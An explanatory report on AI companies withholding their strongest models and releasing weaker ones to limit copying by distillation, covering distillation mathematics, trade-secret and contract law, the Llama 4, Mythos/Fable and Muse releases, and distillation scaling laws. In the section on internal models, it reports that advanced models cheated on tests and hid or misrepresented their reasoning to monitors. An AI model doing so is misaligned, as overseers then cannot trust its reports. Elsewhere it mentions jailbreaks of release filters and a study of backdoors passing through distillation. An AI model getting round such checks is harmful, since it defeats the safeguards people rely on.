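# Withholding the best AI model and releasing a weaker one as a defence against model theft

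## What is withheld, what is released, and what counts as theft?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model. The leading American AI companies mostly keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Customers send text, called a prompt, and get text back, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send thousands of prompts. Customers don't receive the weights, but the replies are enough to train another model to behave similarly. Since early 2025, American companies have accused rivals, most of them Chinese, of doing this on a large scale.

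A company could defend against model theft by keeping its strongest model for its own use and releasing only a smaller one, trained partly on the strong model's outputs. Rivals who copy models by querying them would then have only the weaker one to query. This defence depends on the company having full access to the strong model it learns from, while outsiders can learn only from the weak model's replies.

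### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone collects a large set of prompts, often hard problems in mathematics or programming, and the teacher answers them. Training then gradually adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. Adjustments that fit many examples tend to carry over to similar ones, so the student also improves on prompts outside the set.

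The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They were concerned that a company could afford to train a huge model, or a group of models that voted, but not to run it for large numbers of users. They thought that identifying a model's knowledge with its weights had held researchers back. They instead treated the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a smaller and differently built model could learn. A rival can learn this mapping from a model's outputs too, and so copy the model without access to its weights.

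What the student learns depends on how much of the teacher's output it gets. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word it could produce next. (Strictly, the units are word fragments called tokens.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens, or softens, the probabilities.

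Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the" and the teacher can choose among only three words, with scores of 5 for "mat", 3 for "rug" and 0 for "moon". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 2, they become 69%, 25% and 6%, and the gap between "rug" and "moon" is now large enough to influence the training. Engineers inside the company can train the student to match all three probabilities. They use the same raised temperature for teacher and student during training, then set the student's back to 1.

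An outside customer usually sees only one word, "mat". For a student model that learns from that word alone, the target is 100% for "mat" and zero for everything else, so "rug" counts as being as wrong as "moon". Oriol Vinyals, one of the three Google researchers, gave a similar example from image recognition in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. He said that the older training method penalised confusing a dog with a fox as much as confusing a dog with a pizza. The customer could estimate the missing probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the replies, but "moon" would turn up only about once in 170 tries, and those tries would yield one number for one position in one sentence.

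The original distillation experiments give some idea of how much a model gains from training on another model's probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training to match a larger network's softened probabilities, while the larger network made 67. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the 146-error network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, tuned on the test digits, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for other digits. In speech recognition, one distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models' predictions. These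 classifiers were small by present standards, so the results don't show how large the gain would be for a modern language model.

A model can also learn a good deal from another model's text alone. A long answer contains thousands of words, and a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer, shows the method as well as the result. Quanta Magazine cites the NovaSky lab at Berkeley, which used distillation to train a reasoning model for less than $450 and reported results similar to those of a much larger open model. The meaning of "distillation" has broadened accordingly. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes current usage as covering training on pairs of prompts and answers, training on reasoning traces where they are available, and using a strong model to grade the student model's attempts.

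Distillation is routine inside AI companies, and many open licences permit it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses "adversarial distillation" to mean only training on another company's model without permission. Here, a copier is anyone who does this. By the Forum's account, authorised developers may have access to the teacher model's probabilities or even its internal activations, while copiers often have only its outputs. Companies typically obscure the full reasoning trace, though copiers try to extract it.

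### The strategy and its forms

When a company withholds its best model, distillation can happen twice. The company distils its internal model, to which it has full access, into a public model. A copier with text access to the public model may then distil it into a model of its own. By this route, the copier can't get any ability of the internal model that the public model never learned. The internal-public gap is the difference between the company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in capability or in months.

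In the simplest form of the strategy, nobody outside the company can use the strongest model. Employees might use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data, and the public sees only the results of that work.

A restricted release gives only selected partners access to the strongest model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos went only to participants in a security programme called Project Glasswing, while Claude Fable gave the public some of Mythos's abilities, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The company knows who its users are and can watch them closely, but every partner adds staff and passwords that an intruder could exploit.

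A company can also keep its large model closed and release a smaller open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. A copier then needs no accounts, faces no query limits, and can read the probability of every word at every step. The company has in effect given up the small model completely, so withholding the large model protects only what it has and the small one lacks.

Two common arrangements can be mistaken for withholding. Companies often sell a small, cheap model alongside their flagship, but this protects nothing because a copier will query the flagship instead. And if a company's small public model is the best it has, it has no stronger model to protect.

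A company can instead release its strongest model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, or put filters around it. That model still answers every permitted question, so someone can copy its skill at programming or mathematics without asking anything forbidden. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that distilled models can keep strong coding ability while learning little of the original's safety training, so the copy may not refuse dangerous requests.

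### Four kinds of loss

People use "model theft" for several different events, and withholding bears on each of them differently.

In adversarial distillation, the copier trains a new model on the outputs of the old one. The copier has to pay for the training, and the new model resembles the old one to some degree. Weight theft means taking the file that contains the model's weights, through intrusion, bribery or an insider. The thief can then run the original model, alter it or use it to train other models, with the same access as the company that built it, including every output probability.

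In unauthorised use, someone uses the model through a stolen password, a false identity or a resold account, without taking the weights. The American security agencies' advisory on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around geographic restrictions. Its accusations are mainly about copying, but it also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. A company can gain from this kind of use without training a student model, but the gain ends when it loses access.

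Research methods can leak too. A rival who learns how a company trained its model can apply the same methods to its own data and computers, without copying or querying the model. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* recounts a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had disclosed training techniques for its Grok 4 model during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI.

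| Loss | What the taker ends up with | How withholding could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through outputs | Training data for a similar model | Could leave copiers with only the weaker model as teacher |
| Weight theft | The model itself | Could change how many machines hold the strongest file, and how much a thief wants it |
| Unauthorised use | Work done by the model while access lasts | Could put the strongest model beyond the reach of false customer accounts |
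| Leaked research methods | Knowledge of how to build a model | Could hide clues in the strongest model's behaviour, though not what staff know |

An intruder who gains access to an internal model but cannot copy the model's weights could still collect its answers and train another model on them.

### The legal status of distillation

Few lawyers would hesitate to call taking a weights file theft, but the term is disputed for distillation. Sokhansanj points out that a distiller downloads neither weights nor source code, and asks what intellectual property has supposedly been stolen.

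Copyright gives AI companies little protection against the copying of their models' replies. American law requires a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court applied to AI output in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) and that the Supreme Court declined to revisit in March 2026. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a survey on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site, explains that copyright therefore doesn't cover purely machine-generated replies. Companies are little better off in Britain and the European Union. According to *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), even where an output is original enough to qualify, the provider has usually passed ownership to the user. Jenkins finds patents no more promising, because a company would probably have to prove that the copy's internal design falls within its patent claims, and showing that the copy behaves similarly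 would not be enough.

The argument is more evenly balanced under trade secret law. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner of a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and its value must come partly from the fact that others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. "Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering, such as buying a product and working out how it functions. Tishler (2026) argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that weights and training methods comfortably meet the definition of a trade secret. Outputs are harder to classify as trade secrets because any customer can see them.

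The companies' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting them on a scale no human could manage might be improper. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Tiwari is more doubtful, because visitors to the website had only implicit permission to look up quotes, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send prompts. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law.

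The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument. Compulife's opponents obtained a large part of an existing secret database, whereas a distiller obtains newly generated text and, later, a model with different weights. The company therefore has to argue that its secret is something as loosely defined as the teacher's capabilities. False accounts help it to show misrepresentation, and therefore improper means, but it still has to show that the distiller obtained a secret. Courts have not yet settled the point. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) described a lawsuit filed that February as a likely test, but in May 2026 Tishler still knew of no published decision directly on the question.

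Contract law gives AI companies a stronger claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and a customer who does so has broken an agreement. But the agreement binds only those who accepted it, so a rival who buys collected outputs from a broker may have breached nothing. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is also generally not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute. Sokhansanj sees more promise in cases where a company has cut off a copier's access and the copier returns under a false name.

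Members of Congress have tried to avoid the property question. As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying to build or improve another model, where the querying evades access controls, relies on false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. A company's own terms of service would therefore help to decide what counts as an attack, and the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that this makes the definition too broad. The bill and a similar Senate bill target foreign entities, and both were still in committee in November 2026. Neither would cover copying between American companies, which does happen. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

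An owner has a much stronger legal claim over a model that customers have never used. The owner can show that it took real measures to keep the model secret, and outsiders cannot find out how it behaves by opening an account. Anyone who obtained its answers without permission would probably have needed a bribe, a break-in or a disloyal employee, all of which fall within the statute's list of improper means. Sokhansanj accepts that the case against distillers would be different if they were obtaining nonpublic reasoning traces or word-by-word probabilities, and an internal model's outputs are nonpublic in the same sense. A restricted release can keep much of this protection if the partners agree to confidentiality.

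Secrecy does not guarantee a legal remedy, however. The judge dismissed xAI's suit in June 2026, partly because xAI had alleged only that OpenAI received what the engineer presented, and passive receipt is not misappropriation. This strategy also limits what stays secret, because the public model has learned from the internal one. Anything a paying customer can discover about the internal model by querying the public one is no longer much of a secret.

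## Who has done this, and for what reasons?

AI companies have trained small public models on larger ones for years, and in 2026 several of them withheld their strongest models from the public. But they have rarely withheld a large model while releasing a smaller one trained on it. Meta did this in 2025, but said it withheld the larger model because it was unfinished. Anthropic said it restricted its Mythos model in 2026 largely because the model was so good at hacking. None of these companies named copying as its main reason for withholding a model, although some commentators suspect it was a factor.

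### Claude Sonnet, Gemma 2 and Llama 4

In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen conjectured that Anthropic had a new version of Opus, its largest Claude model, but was keeping it private and distilling it into Sonnet, a mid-sized model that it sold. This would explain why Sonnet was so capable for a cheap model. Anthropic had improved Sonnet during 2024 but had not released the new Opus that many people expected, and some took this as a sign that the new Opus had failed.

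Gwern argued that a company might withhold a strong model for economic reasons rather than to prevent theft. On this view, the model may be worth more as a producer of training data than as a product, because the chips that serve customers could be generating data instead. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 may make many long attempts at a hard problem before it reaches the right answer. The company can then remove the dead ends from the successful attempt and train its next model on the rest. It would distil the eventual result into a model that is cheap to run, and outsiders might never see the models in between. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1.

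Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the story about Sonnet later that month in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that, contrary to some rumours, its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model in any way. Gwern had written of "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for an October 2024 update that Anthropic also sold as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a very strict reading, Amodei could have meant only the original version. But he was answering rumours of just this kind, and Gwern was inferring from outside the company, so the denial deserves more weight than the conjecture. The denial doesn't affect Gwern's general point that a company could profit from working this way.

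In mid-2024 Google released Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. It openly distilled the two smaller models, training them to match a larger model's probabilities for each next word, and trained the 27-billion model in the ordinary way. Google did this to make the small models better, because a model learns more from a larger model's probabilities than from text alone. Google did not release the weights of its stronger Gemini models, but customers could query them, so releasing Gemma 2 did not keep copiers from getting Gemini's outputs.

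Meta came closer to the full strategy with Llama 4 in April 2025. It let anyone download two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a much larger teacher, Behemoth, which it did not release. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion weights, of which 288 billion were active for any one word, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical review of the models. Scout had 109 billion weights and Maverick had 400 billion, with 17 billion active in each. Meta used codistillation, in which the student learns from a teacher that is still in training. This saves computation because the teacher has to compute its probabilities during its own training anyway.

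Meta said it was "not yet" releasing Behemoth because the model's training had not finished. In the same announcement, it argued that openness was good for developers, Meta and the world. Meta never released Behemoth. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes on the models, attributes this to poor performance, although Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on some science and mathematics tests. The Llama 4 release is a clear example of a company releasing the student models and keeping the teacher, but Meta seems not to have planned it that way.

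### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic first used Mythos internally, giving its staff an early version on February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems while working on them. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours to test the model's behaviour before allowing widespread use, which it had not done with any earlier model.

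Outsiders learned of Mythos by accident. At the end of March a misconfigured publishing system exposed details of the model, as *The Day After Mythos* recounts. On April 7 Anthropic announced a restricted release through Project Glasswing, its security programme. Apple, Mozilla, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners, and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. (At least one group also got in without permission.)

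Anthropic said it decided against a general release of Mythos largely because of the model's hacking skills. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited zero-day flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in about a month and that 99% of them were still unfixed, though Anthropic had not yet said how many it had confirmed. Anthropic wanted its partners to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

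Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for security work. Its hacking skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently, so the company could not simply have left it out. To sell the programming ability without the hacking skill, it would need a weaker model or a filter.

No written rule required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. The company noted in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It also judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Because the decision was discretionary, sceptics had some room to look for other motives.

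For the next nine weeks the public had only weaker Claude models. The strongest was Opus 4.6 in April and Opus 4.8 by June. In its June announcement, Anthropic called Opus 4.8 its next most capable model but did not say whether the model had been trained on any of Mythos's outputs. If it had, those weeks would be an example of the full strategy, but that is a guess.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic (2026) describes them in the system card as "two configurations" of a single new model, although the names suggest a weaker model and a stronger one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the public got a model about as strong as Mythos Preview 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

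Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in the filters around it. Separate AI systems called classifiers check whether each request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, and the customer gets a notice. Anthropic found in early data that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Developers objected strongly to a further restriction on requests about building advanced AI.

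The switch is only useful if Opus 4.8 is clearly less dangerous than Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Their difference in general ability is easier to measure. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put Fable, even with the switch turned on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, the next-best model on its overall index. A customer whose request triggers the switch therefore still gets a very strong answer.

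Fable 5 has all of Mythos's abilities and a filter in front of some of them, so it is not a distilled substitute for Mythos. A distilled model might never have learned some of its teacher's abilities, in which case no trick could bring them out. As with any filtered model, a copier can still learn from Fable's answers to permitted questions, unless a classifier recognises the requests as part of a copying campaign. Anthropic then in effect withholds its best public model for those requests, and the copier can learn only from the answers of a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

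Anthropic also gave a safety reason for this part of the filter, saying that distilling Fable could spread abilities close to those of the best models and that a copier might release them without proper safeguards. It also began storing all business customers' traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Large-scale copying takes many requests.

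Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, credited the filters for the timing of the model's June release. She told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that it was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the filters). However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

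Soon after the release, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports. During those weeks, Anthropic was no longer choosing what to withhold. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a commentary by a technology analyst, says that someone had apparently jailbroken the filters shortly after the launch. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), and OpenAI released that model in stages.

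Anthropic kept the two-name arrangement for its next generation, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

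### Meta's Muse models and the debate over internal models

In October 2026 Meta again released a weaker model while protecting a stronger one, this time on purpose. On October 12 it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at a time.

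Spark Open appears to be an existing model that Meta released with open weights, not a new one distilled from Wonder. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Spark 1.2, part of the model line Meta had launched in April. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the trade site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta gave Spark 1.2 extra safety training for use outside its own servers, and doesn't mention distillation from Wonder.

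Meta has kept the weights of its stronger Wonder models private, but developers can still use the models through Meta's services. This gives some protection against weight theft but almost none against copying through outputs, since a copier can query Wonder too. Releasing Spark may also have given rivals little they lacked. Spark scored 76.4 on one programming test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, although Spark did better than Kimi on a test of choosing and using software tools.

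Meta presented Spark Open as an American answer to the Chinese companies that dominate open-weight AI. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) adds that the company had recently turned to closed models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, after its open Llama models fell behind. Patience (2026), an industry analyst, writes in his newsletter *Patience on AI* that Meta has a paid model and a free one but earns nothing directly from either. He thinks the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers that Wonder needs. If so, a company that gives away its second-best model may undercut its best one even when nobody copies either.

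By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a much stricter form of withholding, in which future frontier models would be kept for internal use only. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

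They were worried about controlling the models. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat on them, and the people Mills spoke to said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the humans monitoring them. Some thought the companies could solve this by keeping their strongest models internal and selling products for business, science and mathematics that draw on them. Customers would get some of the benefit without open access to the models. This is close to the simplest form of the strategy against copying, but the motive is different.

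Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson objected to the premise, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company is responsible for how it trains models and uses them itself, and that it had delayed training on a recent model to allow for more security. Whatever a company's motive for withholding a model, rivals cannot query it to copy it. This was true of an unreleased version of Claude that had by then helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

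### Why did Anthropic hold Mythos back?

Anthropic maintained that it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, a Bloomberg opinion column, reports that some sceptics wondered whether the real reason was that the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In the blog post it accidentally made public in March, the company said that Mythos was very expensive to run and that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*, which quotes the post, adds that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months and that its service had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. So computing power was an obstacle to a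 general release whether or not the model was dangerous, and "purely" was probably too strong.

Anthropic's prices also suggest that it had found a cheaper way to serve a model of this strength, though price is an imperfect guide to cost. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, but by June it was charging only twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 arrived at the same time as the new filters, so we can't tell from its release date whether Anthropic had been waiting for the filters or for a cheaper model.

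A shortage doesn't explain the form of the April restriction, however. A company short of chips can raise prices or limit how much each customer uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It included that model in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use until capacity improved. In April it had instead picked partners that maintained important software and limited them to security work. These are precautions against misuse, and they would be an odd way to ration computing power.

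The June release strengthens the case that Anthropic restricted access because it was worried about misuse. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model and are sold at the same price, yet Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. Running Mythos 5 should take about as much computing power as running Fable 5, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the different treatment, and neither can general concern about copying, since any customer could query the same model through Fable 5. The selected partners got the model with some of its safeguards lifted, which is a reason to vet them only if Anthropic took the danger of misuse seriously.

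Anthropic could have been sincere about the danger and still have overestimated it. Lee mentions outside analyses suggesting that Mythos's advance might have been smaller than billed. The Stratechery analyst, however, after using Fable, found it plausible that the model was better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious release was justified. That is one user's impression, based more on a general sense of the model's ability than on a test of its hacking.

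The explanation that the restricted release protects against copying comes mostly from commentators. Nine days after the release, The Economist argued in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) that the surest way to stop rivals from distilling a model is to deny them access. It noted that Anthropic had complained in February about large-scale copying by three Chinese companies. AIChief, a news site, observed that distillation threatens the advantage that leading companies buy with their huge spending, and that a selective release also gives them something special to offer large business customers.

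The Economist saw other commercial benefits. Exclusivity is good marketing, and one Asian bank's board summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access to Mythos. Withholding a model also weakens independent software that lets customers switch between companies' models, such as the programming tool Cursor. The makers of such software can't easily build products around a model they can't use, so customers may turn to the model-maker's own tools. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. Like any company statement, this is self-interested, but nine weeks without general sales of its best model must have cost Anthropic some revenue.

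From April to June, the restriction kept Mythos from copiers who had no access to a partner's account, but Anthropic's later conduct suggests that copying was a secondary concern. Once the company had its filters, it offered the same class of model to anyone who would pay, with a classifier to catch suspected copiers. If its main aim had been to keep rivals from learning from its best model, it would more likely have kept Mythos closed and sold a distilled version.

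## How much can a copier learn from the weaker model?

Copying a better model usually produces a better copy, so a company that withholds its best model limits what copiers can learn. But a copier that starts with a strong model of its own and has the computing power to train it further can surpass the model it copied. The effect of withholding therefore depends heavily on the copier's own resources.

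### What a weaker teacher does to its student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student model's performance depends on its teacher's. They trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, used some as teachers to train others from scratch, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. The students learned from the probabilities their teachers assigned to every possible next token.

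The formula predicts the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text. For each word, take the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and take the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11%. The formula starts from the teacher's loss and adds a product of three factors:

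$$L_S = L_T + P \times Q \times R$$

The factors are:

$$P = L_T^{-c_0}, \qquad Q = \left(1+u^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad R = \left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

- $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's.
- $N_S$ is the student's number of weights, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the text it learns from.
- $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached after ordinary training, without a teacher, on the same amount of text.
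- $u$ is $L_T$ divided by $d_1\widetilde{L}_S$, which compares the teacher with what the student could do alone.
- The rest are fitted constants: $A'=2243$, $B'=24181$, $\alpha'=0.321$, $\beta'=0.637$, $\gamma'=0.764$, $c_0=2.549$, $c_1=522.6$, $d_1=1.315$ and $f_1=0.090$.

The factor $R$ reflects how hard it is for this student to imitate any teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factors $P$ and $Q$ depend on the teacher and grow as the teacher gets stronger, so a student falls further short of a strong teacher than of a weak one. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula. In the experiments it mattered only through the teacher's loss, so a small public model can teach a copier as much as a large one that predicts text equally well.

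Take a student with 1.82 billion weights that learns from 36.4 billion tokens. Ordinary training would bring it to a loss of 2.251, and $R$ comes to 1.948. With a weak teacher, whose own loss is 2.2, the student reaches

$$L_S = 2.2 + 0.134 \times 0.181 \times 1.948 \approx 2.247$$

and with a strong teacher, whose loss is 2.0, it reaches

$$L_S = 2.0 + 0.171 \times 0.549 \times 1.948 \approx 2.183$$

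For this student, withholding the strong teacher removes nearly all the benefit of copying. The student could have reached 2.251 with no teacher. The strong teacher improves on that by 0.068 and the weak teacher by 0.004, which is far smaller than the formula's typical error of up to 1%. Withholding looks like a weaker defence if the students are compared only with each other, because the teachers differ by 0.2 and the students by 0.065, so about a third of the strong teacher's advantage passes to the student.

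Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues are consistent with this. Among students trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the one with 1.82 billion weights did better with distillation than with ordinary training only when its teacher came from the group with the largest computing budget. The smallest student, with 198 million weights, did better with every teacher tested. The experiments also showed that ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough text and computing power, and that larger students need more of both.

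These exact figures won't carry over to a real copier, who usually has only text to work with and starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. Lower loss is also an imperfect measure of skill, since most of the models in the study scored close to chance on the harder tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Even so, copying a teacher probably won't help a real copier much unless the teacher is clearly better than what the student could manage alone.

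### When a better teacher makes a worse student

According to the formula, making the teacher stronger helps only up to a point. The same student does as follows with a wider range of teachers:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.251 |
| 2.2 | 2.247 |
| 2.0 | 2.183 |
| 1.7 | 2.156 |
| 1.5 | 2.176 |

This student does best with a teacher whose loss is about 1.7, and slightly worse with a better teacher at 1.5. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The last two rows are extrapolations, because even a model at the top of the study's ranges, with 12.6 billion weights and 512 billion tokens of training, would reach a loss of only about 1.9. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw the reversal in their experiments. As teachers improved, students matched the teachers' probabilities less and less closely, until the students could no longer benefit from the improvement.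 A larger student, or one with more training text, can benefit from a stronger teacher.

Withholding the best model therefore protects least against people who want small models. Someone building a model for a phone might learn as much from the public model as from the internal one, or even more. But a rival such as DeepSeek has trained a model with 671 billion weights, and a student of that size could probably still benefit from a stronger teacher. The capacity gap thus gives the company little reason to think its internal model would be useless to serious competitors.

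The capacity gap may also matter less when students learn from written reasoning. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran an earlier experiment that had found a gap. In most cases, learning from either teacher had left the student worse at mathematics than before, so the experiment had compared which teacher harmed the student less. The earlier researchers had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the harder ones that only the stronger teacher could solve.

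Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, they still found signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. But where one teacher was much better than the other, it produced better or equally good students at every student size. This advantage came mostly from supplying more correct examples. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead largely disappeared when the researchers equalised the numbers. Most of these results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task, so the results for individual tasks are noisy.

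If this is right, withholding the best model mainly deprives a copier of correct solutions to hard problems. The copier can make up some of the shortage by asking the public model the same question many times and keeping the answers that pass a check. This doesn't help with problems the public model never solves.

A copier can also change teachers as its student improves. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that start a student on a weaker teacher and later move it to stronger ones. A company's successive public models provide roughly this sequence. The copier would lack the internal model only at the last stage, though that is when its student could learn the most from it.

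### Learning from text alone

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared students that learned from a teacher's text with students that learned from its full probabilities, measuring how much of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt) they picked up. In one group of Qwen models, the text-only students picked up 77% as much of the effect as those given full probabilities. In a group of Llama models, the figure was 49%. A backdoor isn't a skill, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how much mathematical or programming ability a student would pick up from text.

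Some of the loss comes from a mismatch in style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, describes a "perplexity premium", meaning that a student learns less well from text it would have been unlikely to write itself. Small students can't avoid the problem by learning from their own successes, because a model with 4 billion weights succeeds too rarely on realistic web tasks. The researchers therefore kept a strong outside teacher but held its lessons close to the situations and phrasing the student would produce.

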